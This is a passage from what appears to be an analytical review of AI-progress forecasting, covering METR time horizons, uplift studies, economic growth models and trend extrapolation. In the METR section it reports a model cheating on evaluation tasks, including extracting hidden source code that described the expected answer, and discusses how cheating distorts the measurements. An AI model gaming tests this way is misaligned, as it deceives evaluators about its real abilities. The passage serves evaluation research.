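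An error that multiplied every horizon by the same factor would do less harm. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a four-month doubling time, that would move a forecast by about five months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. One possible bias, still untested, is that stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks. If they did, METR has underestimated the length of those tasks, and horizons have grown faster than its trend shows.

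The choice of tasks matters more for the trend. METR's old task suite gave a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023, and the enlarged suite gave 131 days, because it lowered the measured horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. The intervals around the two estimates overlap, but forecasters who extend the trend for years get quite different dates from them.

Cheating also makes a model's time horizon harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had run with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR reported that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts. Suppose, for example, that a model makes ten attempts at a 20-hour task, of which four succeed honestly,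 four succeed by cheating and two fail. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% if METR drops those attempts. The task is beyond the model's 50% horizon in the first case and within it in the other two. Counting cheating as failure seems right for a forecast of useful work, but it may understate what the model could do if it tried to solve the task honestly.

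METR has since broadened its tests. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five selected tasks, including a low-budget contest in training a small language model and a test of conceptual argument. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the horizon measurements. The update included much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Designing a good evaluation is part of AI research, so a long horizon on automatically scored tasks may not be a good measure of research ability.

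### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single index. Its method resembles the one behind METR's curve, but it infers each benchmark's difficulty from AI models' scores instead of from how long tasks take humans, so the index can cover models and subjects that METR has not measured. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian-language report on OpenAI's figures, Epoch AI puts progress since late 2024 at 14 points a year, and an internal version of the index at OpenAI has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

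Lewis (2026) explains in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units. One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale, but a gain of five index points at the bottom may be a larger or smaller improvement than five points at the top. A claim that progress has doubled in speed therefore depends on the scale used.

The index is easier to interpret when compared with another measure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months, which is close to METR's own recent trend. Both measures rely on tasks that a computer can mark, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI compared several curves by how well they predicted held-out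 data and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics: its own index, METR's horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The acceleration seemed to come from models trained to reason at length before answering.

### Uplift

Most models of takeoff also require an estimate of how much AI already speeds up the people who build it. Capability measures can't provide this, because a tool that passes tests may still save its user little time. The most careful evidence is a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut their time by 20%.

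The developers used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is a poor guide to the effect of current tools. The gap between what they believed and what happened is still a good reason to distrust surveys of uplift. METR has had trouble repeating the trial. In its February progress report, METR (2026) said it was redesigning the study because developers' expectations of a speed-up had begun to affect the work under study, and because some developers ran several agents at once, which makes it hard to tell how long any one task took.

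Surveys are easier to run, but their answers vary widely. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If they are right, the remaining 60% with agents could do at least as much as the full team without agents, which implies an uplift of about 1.7. People may not act the way they answered, but answering requires them to compare AI with something of known value.

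### Automation inside the laboratories

Outsiders depend on AI companies for direct evidence about AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete internal research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varies by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

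Applying METR's formula to these figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths of the two groups, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. Two points are barely enough to draw a curve, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. Still, the results suggest that agents became much more likely to finish hard tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

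Naam, using fuller data, similarly concludes that the benchmark charts are badly misleading about both present ability and future growth. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and at about 9 minutes inside Google. Horizons projected from capability scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR's human times come from people new to the project, and a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. A constant gap would delay a forecast by a few doublings, but Naam thinks the gap is widening, which would mean the benchmark trend is also too fast. His evidence for the widening covers only a few months, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the agents improved. If those tasks were harder, the success rates understate the improvement.

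METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and found that the company's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Their overall estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, which considers more than the index, ranges from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but were very uncertain about that share.

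The result depends partly on which models are included. The technical document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model had given a figure of 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace. Including the newest internal models makes sense if the aim is to measure current progress, but outsiders cannot then repeat the calculation.

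METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. Naam points to an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of it. He adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. There isn't enough public evidence to settle the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations even for the researchers who saw it. A forecaster can reasonably use the acceleration of 1.9 as an estimate for one company's index, but the 80% share attributed to AI needs a much wider distribution.

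### The missing measurements

Two quantities matter greatly to models in which AI speeds up its own development, and nobody measures either of them well. One is the share of AI research that AI can already do. Kwa guesses that it was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which implies an uplift between 1.33 and 2 if the automated work takes almost no time and people still do the rest. He suggests improving on the guess by running randomised trials, asking laboratory staff, or collecting transcripts of real work with agents and judging the agents' success and the tasks' difficulty against tasks of known length. OpenAI's success rates come closest to the last of these, but they would be more useful if the company published enough detail for others to check how it estimates difficulty and success.

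The other quantity is how quickly that share rises as AI improves. Kwa's range implies that effective compute must grow between 4.5-fold and 67-fold to raise the automated share from 50% to 73%. At 13-fold growth per year, that would take between 7 and 20 months. He proposes repeating uplift studies over several years, counting how many kinds of work AI takes over each year, or correcting the time horizon for the difference between benchmarks and real work. He also suggests giving older models the tasks that people now give to newer ones. This would avoid the main weakness in OpenAI's figures because the tasks stay the same. A laboratory that still has its old models could run the comparison now.

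## Models of economic growth

Historians' estimates of the size of the world economy cover thousands of years, far longer than any measurement of AI. Several forecasters have therefore modelled the Singularity as a change in economic growth and looked for signs of it in those estimates.

The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output took from the year 0, using estimates by the economic historian Brad De Long. The doublings took about 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, and the last ended in 1975. At a constant growth rate, every doubling would have taken the same time. The first doubling after 1975 took 20 years, and the next took longer. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* leaves open whether forecasters should give more weight to the long acceleration or to the recent slowdown.

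### Growth that rises with size

Many of the models that Sandberg reviews behave like one simple equation:

X′ = gX^φ

X is the size of the economy or the stock of knowledge, X′ is the amount it grows in a year, and g is a constant. The growth rate is r = X′/X = gX^(φ−1). If φ is 1, the rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If φ is below 1, the rate falls as X gets bigger. If φ is above 1, the rate rises, and integrating the equation from today's size X₀ shows what follows:

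X^(1−φ) = X₀^(1−φ) − (φ−1)gt

When φ is above 1, the left side shrinks to zero as X grows without limit. The right side reaches zero at t = X₀^(1−φ) / ((φ−1)g). Since today's growth rate is r = gX₀^(φ−1), that date is

T = 1 / (r(φ−1))

If X initially grows at 3% a year, it becomes infinite after 67 years when φ = 1.5 and after 333 years when φ = 1.1. With φ = 1.5, the first doubling takes about 20 years, the second 14 and the third 10. Each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 67 years. This pattern is called hyperbolic growth, and the point at which X becomes infinite is called a finite-time singularity.

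A small change to a growth equation can turn very fast growth into infinite growth. If X′ = (1 + log X)X, the logarithm of X grows exponentially, but X stays finite at every date. If the logarithm in the equation is squared, X becomes infinite in finite time. The two equations would be very hard to distinguish using historical data.

No economy can produce an infinite amount, so some growth theorists rule out any φ above 1. Sandberg objects that a simplified model doesn't have to hold for all time. Newton's theory of gravity also produces infinities, and physicists still use it to calculate orbits. An infinity in a growth model means that something missing from the equation must take over by then. The years before it may still deserve attention, because with φ = 1.5, growth passes 20% a year ten years before T, while output is still finite.

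### Kremer's population model

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to 2,000 years of world population. It reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer offered an economic explanation for such curves. In his model, output Y depends on technology A and population L:

Y = Y₀(AL)^(1−α), with α between 0 and 1

A′ = BLA

The exponent below 1 gives diminishing returns, as when more people farm the same land. The second equation says that more people have more ideas and that new technology builds on old. Kremer also assumed that income per person, Y/L, stays at subsistence, so any extra output supports extra people. It follows that L^α is proportional to A^(1−α), and therefore

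L′/L = [B(1−α)/α] L

The growth rate of population is proportional to population, which means that φ is 2. Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years and found that it roughly held. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, reports two of Kremer's estimates, which are 2.03 and 2.22 when converted to φ.

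The pattern then broke down. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, when the formula for T would have predicted an infinite population 48 years later, in 2016. The growth rate has since halved. Kremer's assumption about subsistence no longer held, because people had fewer children as they grew richer.

### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) models history as a few long periods of exponential growth separated by rare jumps, rather than as a single accelerating curve. Hanson fitted this model to 54 estimates of world output spanning two million years.

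| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

When Hanson wrote, world output was doubling about every 15 years. He attributed the gap between this and his model's 6.3-year doubling time to a slow transition that was still under way. Growth has not moved towards the faster pace since then; by Roodman's figures, output took 19 years to double after 2000.

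Each mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. Hanson assumed that the next jump would resemble one of three earlier jumps, including the one from the growth of animal brains to the growth of hunting societies. Depending on which jump he used, the new doubling time was 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of another version, Hanson writes that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode might have a doubling time measured in days. The three figures are close together, but they come from only three jumps, one of which is from brains to economies.

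Hanson's dates for the next growth mode vary much more. If industry lasts for as many doublings of output as farming or hunting did, it should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give dates from 2067 to 2120. Hanson also checked what his preferred model would have forecast from data up to 1900. It gave a 22-fold rise in output over the twentieth century. Output actually rose 37-fold, and the forecast was too low mainly because the model put the industrial transition 40 years too late. He concluded that the model was less reliable about timing than about growth rates.

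The average error of his fit was 1.7%, against 10% for a hyperbola that reached infinity in 2004. This comparison favours his model less than it seems to, because his model has eight adjustable parameters and a simple hyperbola has only two or three.

### Roodman's distribution

Roodman returned to the accelerating curve but added chance. In simplified form, his growth rate is

r = sX^(φ−1) + δ + ε

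Here, s is a constant, δ is a steady drift such as depreciation, and ε is a random shock at every instant. A shock changes the size of the economy, which changes all later growth, so a plague or an early invention can move the take-off by thousands of years. In 20 simulated histories starting in 10,000 BC, one economy exploded by 3000 BC, while others still had not by AD 5000.

His preferred estimate of φ is 1.55. Starting from output in 2019, the median date of explosion is 2047, and the chance that growth never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. In his plain-language account, Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, gives a 95% range of 16 years either side of 2047. That range describes how precisely he can estimate the median if the equation is right. It makes no allowance for the equation being wrong. Fitting the model to other versions of the output data moves the median by 3 to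 13 years, and fitting it to population moves it by more than a century:

| Data | Median date of explosion |
|---|---|
| World output since 10,000 BC (preferred) | 2047 |
| The same, with the oldest figures cut by 63% | 2050 |
| The same, with the oldest figures multiplied by 2.7 | 2043 |
| World output since 1 million BC | 2041 |
| The same, with yearly instead of ten-yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
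| World population since 10,000 BC | 2175 |

This forecast implies too high a growth rate. With φ = 1.55, an explosion 28 years after 2019 requires output to have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. Actual growth averaged 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019, and starting from that rate moves the date to the late 2060s. The forecast has also moved later with more data. Roodman's median was 2031 when he used data only up to 2000, and adding the next 19 years of data delayed it by 16 years.

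Roodman himself reports similar problems. When he refitted the model at each point using only earlier data, growth in the nineteenth century was far above the forecasts, and growth since 1990 was well below them. The model does worse when applied to income per person, with the median simulated economy exploding by 6600 BC.

He doesn't expect infinite output. Investment and invention take time, which hardly matters when growth is 1% a year but would matter a great deal at 1% an hour. People would also change how much they save, and energy is limited. In one of his simulations, production depletes natural resources, and output rises sharply before falling to zero. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that it could either explode or collapse. His evidence supports this conclusion better than the much stronger claim of a date of 2047.

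### Ancient figures and chosen turning points

The oldest figures in these series are rough guesses. Roodman's estimate of output for 10,000 BC is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year. For many dates before 1500 he had only population estimates, so he assumed that income had risen and fallen with population. His series therefore shows income per person falling between 1300 and 1400, although historians think European incomes rose after the Black Death. The population estimates agree fairly well with one another, but this is partly because researchers copied earlier work.

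A commenter on *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues that the last century doesn't fit the model, so the whole case depends on estimates going back 10,000 years. The table shows that raising or lowering the old figures together makes little difference, but it doesn't cover errors that change the shape of the curve. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, a writer who appears to be Roodman concedes that with data this bad, advanced statistics may add little to informal argument.

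Forecasts based on historical turning points are weaker still. Sandberg warns that people remember recent events better, find them more dramatic, and can easily pick events that fit their expectations. Theodore Modis collected turning points from many sources and fitted an S-shaped curve, which placed the present about halfway through the growth of complexity. Ray Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the rate of fundamental change was doubling every decade. Since the data support both conclusions, they are little help in choosing between them.

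### Why AI might restart the acceleration

Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) asks whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year before 2100. The question matters for AI timelines because Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by 20–30% a year. Davidson starts from the demographic change that ended Kremer's pattern. For most of history, more output led to more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. That loop broke when richer societies stopped having more children, which can explain why income per person in the leading economies has grown steadily for 150 years. AI could restore the loop if it did the work of people, because output could then buy more labour.

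In a simplified version of the equations, output is Y = AK^(1/3)L^(2/3), where A is the level of technology, K is the stock of machines and buildings, and L is labor. Suppose people invest a constant share of output, and doubling technology takes 16 times as much accumulated investment, so that A grows as K^(1/4). Roodman's adaptation of a study of American research suggests that new ideas are about that hard to find.

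If the workforce L is fixed, output grows as K^(1/3 + 1/4), or K^0.58. This is Sandberg's equation with φ = 0.58, so growth slows. If machines can do everything workers do, K replaces L and output grows as K^(1 + 1/4). φ is then 1.25 and growth accelerates, even though ideas are just as hard to find. If a tenth of production depends on land and minerals that nobody can make more of, φ is still 1.15.

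How fast this happens depends largely on the price of machine labour. At today's growth rate of about 3%, the singularity would be 133 years away if φ = 1.25. But suppose a machine worker costs $100,000 and earns $60,000 a year after running costs. If its owner reinvests half of that and a tenth of the machines wear out each year, the number of machines grows by 20% a year. If the price falls to $75,000, it grows by 30%, which is Davidson's threshold.

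### Bottlenecks

That example assumes that every additional machine finds equally valuable work. The economist William Nordhaus doubts that more computing alone can do so much, because people cannot eat electronic output and production also needs labour, energy and materials. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, makes the answer depend on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. Suppose information technology and labour start out equally important, and the supply of information technology then rises a thousandfold while labour stays the same. A standard production formula gives these results:

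| Elasticity of substitution | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 1.25 | 96 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even an infinite amount of computing could at most double output, because labour would limit production. Information technology takes over a growing share of production if the elasticity is above 1. In Nordhaus's simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, the effectiveness of information capital improves by 10% a year, and economic growth becomes extreme after about 70 years. Wages also rise very fast, although labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

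Consumer spending gives some evidence of bottlenecks. Nordhaus examined 89 categories of American consumption from 1929 to 2012 and found that those whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending. As some goods become cheaper, people spend relatively more on goods that remain expensive, which holds back overall growth. The effect was small, about 0.1 percentage points a year.

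A bottleneck limits how far output can rise, but it doesn't necessarily prevent a burst of growth. If AI did nine tenths of all work and people moved to the remaining tenth, output could rise tenfold. If that took eight years, growth would average 33% a year before it slowed.

Sustained explosive growth requires AI to do nearly all work, including new kinds. Nordhaus notes that labour productivity doubles when an aircraft needs one pilot instead of two, and becomes infinite when it needs none. In a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, innovation keeps creating complex tasks that people do better than machines. Nordhaus replies that superintelligent machines could learn new tasks faster than the economy created them. Elasticities estimated from past data cannot settle this, because computers in that period mostly helped workers instead of replacing them.

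Energy may be harder to replace than labour. Nordhaus calculates that the energy needed for a computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the early computer ENIAC. The energy needed to make steel or heat a house has not fallen nearly as much.

### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus also worked out what economic statistics should show if a singularity driven by information technology were approaching, and compared these predictions with American data, most of it ending between 2012 and 2015.

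| What the statistics should show | Result |
|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous, since the elasticity is close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Negative |
| Information technology's share of capital is rising | Positive |
| Productivity is surging outside information technology, which would reveal gains that official figures miss | Negative |

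Two of the six tests were positive, and he called both results weak. He dated the Singularity to when growth passed 20% a year, which in his simulation happened when capital received about 80% of income. If capital's share kept rising at its pace since 2000, it would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. The other positive test put the Singularity more than a century away.

*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias responding to an earlier draft of the paper, reported that the data contradicted four of the six predictions. After a journal published the paper in 2021, the forum post *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* asked whether we can learn much about AI timelines from such tests.

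These tests are good evidence that information technology was not causing an economic explosion by the mid-2010s, but weaker evidence about later decades. He calculated his dates by extending past trends at a steady pace, although his own theory predicts that the pace will rise. The tests also detect AI's effects only when it changes the whole economy, so a feedback loop inside AI research could run for some time before it affected any of these statistics.

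## Extrapolating from the record so far

Some forecasting methods need much less than growth models, which require a theory of what drives the economy and estimates of output going back thousands of years. The simplest uses only the fact that people have tried for decades to build human-level AI and have not succeeded. Others extend one measured trend, such as the length of tasks AI can complete or the money it earns, until it reaches a chosen level.

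### A coin of unknown weight

Suppose someone tosses a coin once a year, and human-level AI arrives the first time it lands heads. Nobody knows the chance of heads. AI research became a field at a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by 2026 the coin had landed tails 70 times. If the chance of heads were 10% a year, the probability of 70 tails in a row would be about 0.06%. At 1% a year it would be 49%, and at 0.1% it would be 93%. The record is strong evidence against a high yearly chance, but it does little to distinguish a 1% chance, where the average wait is a century, from a 0.1% chance, where it is a millennium.

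A forecast also requires a starting belief about the weighting. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every yearly chance p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The probability of n tails in a row is then the average of (1−p)ⁿ over all those values:

∫₀¹ (1−p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n+1)

The probability of n + m tails is likewise 1/(n+m+1). Dividing this by 1/(n+1) gives the chance that m more tails follow the first n, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of at least one head in the next m years:

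P = m / (n+m+1)

For a single year this is 1/(n+2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. After 70 years without success, the chance of success within the next 10 years is 10/81, or about 12%. The chance within the next 71 years is 50%, so the median remaining wait is about as long as the wait so far.

If the count starts in 2012, when large neural networks began to win image-recognition contests and most of the field turned to them, there have been only 14 failures, so the chance within 10 years is 10/25, or 40%. The two calculations differ only in their reference class, the set of past attempts that the forecaster treats as comparable with the next one. Counting from 1956 gives a year of work on the hand-written programs of the 1960s the same chance of success as a year with today's computers. Counting from 2012 avoids this, but the record is then so short that the starting belief largely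 determines the answer.

That starting belief is far too optimistic. With no failures yet, the formula gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten. Anyone applying it at the start of 2012 would have thought human-level AI very likely by 2022. The 40% comes from the same optimistic starting belief, lowered by 14 failures.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, replaced the 50% with a lower figure. He was forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/N, his preferred version of the formula is

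P = m / (N+n+m−1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. There is an even chance of success within the first N−1 years, so a forecaster can choose N by asking how long such a project should take. These are the chances of success within the ten years from 2026:

| Chance of success in the first year | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
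| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

If the first-year chance is low, the start date hardly matters, because someone who expected the work to take centuries learns little from either 14 or 70 failures. The choice of N matters much more. Davidson compared AGI with four kinds of past or present project. The most relevant, in his view, were ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years, but they were all successes, so he adjusted for the failures missing from the list and arrived at a conservative estimate of 1/300. The rarity of inventions that transformed work and society suggested a figure below 1/130. He had the best data on well-known mathematical conjectures, which are solved at a rate of roughly 1 in 170 per year, but proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI.

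He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle. He called all these arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

As alternatives to one-year trials, Davidson used 1% increases in the total years of work that AI researchers had done and 1% increases in the computing power used for the largest training run. A tenfold increase contains about 231 such trials whether it takes two years or twenty, so a faster-growing field has more trials per year. He set the chance of success per trial so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research, would get the same forecast as it did with one-year trials. The number of AI papers was growing at about 11% a year, which meant roughly two and a half times as many trials per year as at 4.3% growth.

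His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% when he measured the record in calendar years, 8% in researcher-years and 15% in computing power. Combining the three and allowing for the chance that AGI is impossible gave 8%, and plausible inputs gave anything from 1% to 18%. His central estimate for AGI by 2100 was only 20%.

A reader commenting on a forum copy of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* called the method useless because a "first trial" at building AGI is not a definite event and has no sensible probability. This is a fair criticism of the coin analogy, but it weakens the forecast less. An N of 300 amounts to a 25% chance of success within the first century of effort, and one can accept or reject that belief without imagining any trials. Davidson also tested models that require researchers to complete several steps in order. These gave much lower probabilities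 in the early years, but after a few decades their estimates were within a factor of two of the simple model's.

The method's more serious weakness is that it ignores how capable AI systems are. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI, but it now makes them look too low. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), his distribution puts the 10th percentile at about 2044 and the median after 2100. Davidson meant people to update this distribution with evidence from AI systems themselves, and someone who expects AGI around 2030 must think that evidence is strong enough to outweigh it. He also concluded that the failure to develop AGI so far is not strong evidence that it is far away, which still holds.

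### Extending the time horizon

The simplest way to use evidence from AI systems is to assume that a measured quantity will keep doubling at a constant pace:

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target / present value)

Forecasters usually extrapolate METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. Claude Mythos Preview, tested in spring 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. From 16 hours, the horizon must double log₂(167/16) = 3.4 times to reach a work-month of about 167 hours, and 7.0 times to reach a work-year of 2,000 hours.

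| Doubling time | Time to a work-month | Time to a work-year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 20 months |
| 4 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 207 days | 23 months | 47 months |

The dates for a work-year run from late 2027 to early 2030. The longest wait in the table is 4.8 times the shortest. The choice of doubling time accounts for a factor of 2.3 and the choice of target for a factor of 2.1, so the two matter about equally.

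The starting value is also uncertain. If the true value is 8 or 32 hours, every date moves by one doubling time, or three to seven months. Requiring greater reliability has a larger effect. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gave that model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, a difference of 3.4 doublings. If both horizons doubled every four months, the 80% horizon would reach any given length about 14 months after the 50% horizon.

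Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to the milestone people care about. The AI Futures Project doubts that any finite horizon clearly corresponds to an Automated Coder. If the right target were a hundred work-years instead of one, reaching it would take 13.6 doublings, or four and a half years at four months per doubling.

Early readers of METR's work skipped this step. In spring 2025, the best public model had a horizon of about an hour. At the original doubling time of seven months, the horizon would reach a work-month in a little over four years. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, people widely took this as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers was less than five years away. The article argued that METR's study had little bearing on that question, except as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. It was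 right that completing month-long test tasks is different from replacing workers. However, the trend turned out to be too slow. The horizon grew from 1 hour to 16 in little more than a year, while four doublings at the old pace would have taken 28 months.

### Which doubling time to use

The doubling times in the table come from different periods. METR's January 2026 estimate for the period since 2024 was 89 days, later analyses gave about four months, and 207 days is close to the average since 2019. An estimate from a longer period draws on more models, so chance affects it less, but it also reflects methods that companies no longer use.

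The main argument that progress will return to a slower pace concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Companies began to expand it rapidly around 2024, from a low base. Once it takes up most of the computing power in a training run, it can grow only as fast as the whole run does, so part of the recent acceleration should be temporary. Kokotajlo found this argument persuasive at the end of 2025.

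The evidence since then has gone against him. METR's November 2026 report found that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed. Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Kokotajlo had given this kind of acceleration about a 4% chance. Lifland moved his median forecast for AI that can do all AI research from about 2030 to 2027, and METR's report was the biggest single reason.

A three-year revision in response to one report suggests that the earlier forecast depended heavily on an assumption about the trend. Mowshowitz welcomes the direction of the change but asks why people were so sensitive to the exact points on Anthropic's graph, since the company had been describing faster progress for months. Infobae reports that METR warned growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If it was, some of the apparent doubling in speed reflects a low baseline, and a forecaster who extends the new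 pace will predict dates that are too early.

### Extending uplift

The AI Futures Project now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, because it has a clearer target. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so the project subtracts 1 and assumes that the remainder doubles at a constant pace. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the remainder doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On those estimates, the remainder would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2028.

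Raising the target from 20 to 32, the figure from the group's full model, adds less than four months. The present value matters more. Starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo took from METR's research on developers and treated as roughly a lower bound, the same calculation takes 44 months. The doubling time rests partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose answers rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. That implies a doubling every two months, or about three and a half after a correction for an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of respect for colleagues who thought the pace was slower. Forecasts based on uplift therefore have a better target than those based on the time horizon, but they rely on much worse measurements.

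### Extending revenue

Revenue is easier to measure, and customers have a reason not to pay for abilities that exist only on benchmarks. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project took revenue of about $20 billion a year at the frontier AI companies, growing 4.1-fold a year, and asked when it would reach $100 trillion, most of the output of the world economy. The target is 5,000 times the starting value:

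t = ln 5,000 / ln 4.1 ≈ 6.0 years

This extrapolation puts the date around the end of 2031. The paper gives the result some weight but admits that it is somewhat silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. AI might be an exception because it could in principle do every kind of work.

The result is very sensitive to the growth rate. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue roughly tripled in a year, from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and then more than tripled in one quarter. If the $20 billion grew 3-fold a year, it would reach $100 trillion in the autumn of 2033, and if it grew 9-fold, in late 2029. The paper also notes that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely even double it in a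 year, so there are almost no past examples of how long growth like this can last.

It is also unclear how much revenue would correspond to a given level of AI ability. If competition drove prices down, AI could do most of the world's work while its makers earned far less than $100 trillion. A company can raise revenue without improving its models, by using more of its chips to serve customers or by charging more for each answer.

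In August 2026, the AI Futures Project changed the method to project revenue from capability instead of the date, because revenue has so far grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the index rose by only 7.5 points a year, half its recent pace, revenue would grow 3.2-fold a year. The project also lowered the revenue target, which is now a guess at what the leading company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the project expected the leading company's growth to slow and used a current rate of fivefold to sevenfold a year.

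Estimates based on time horizon, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which surprised the authors and made them somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because all three dates depend on the same projection of effective compute. In their full model, each method only sets how much effective compute the milestone requires, and the projection then converts that amount into a date, so an error in the projection would move all three dates together. The authors also chose most of the inputs by judgement, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

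### Inputs, feedback and bends

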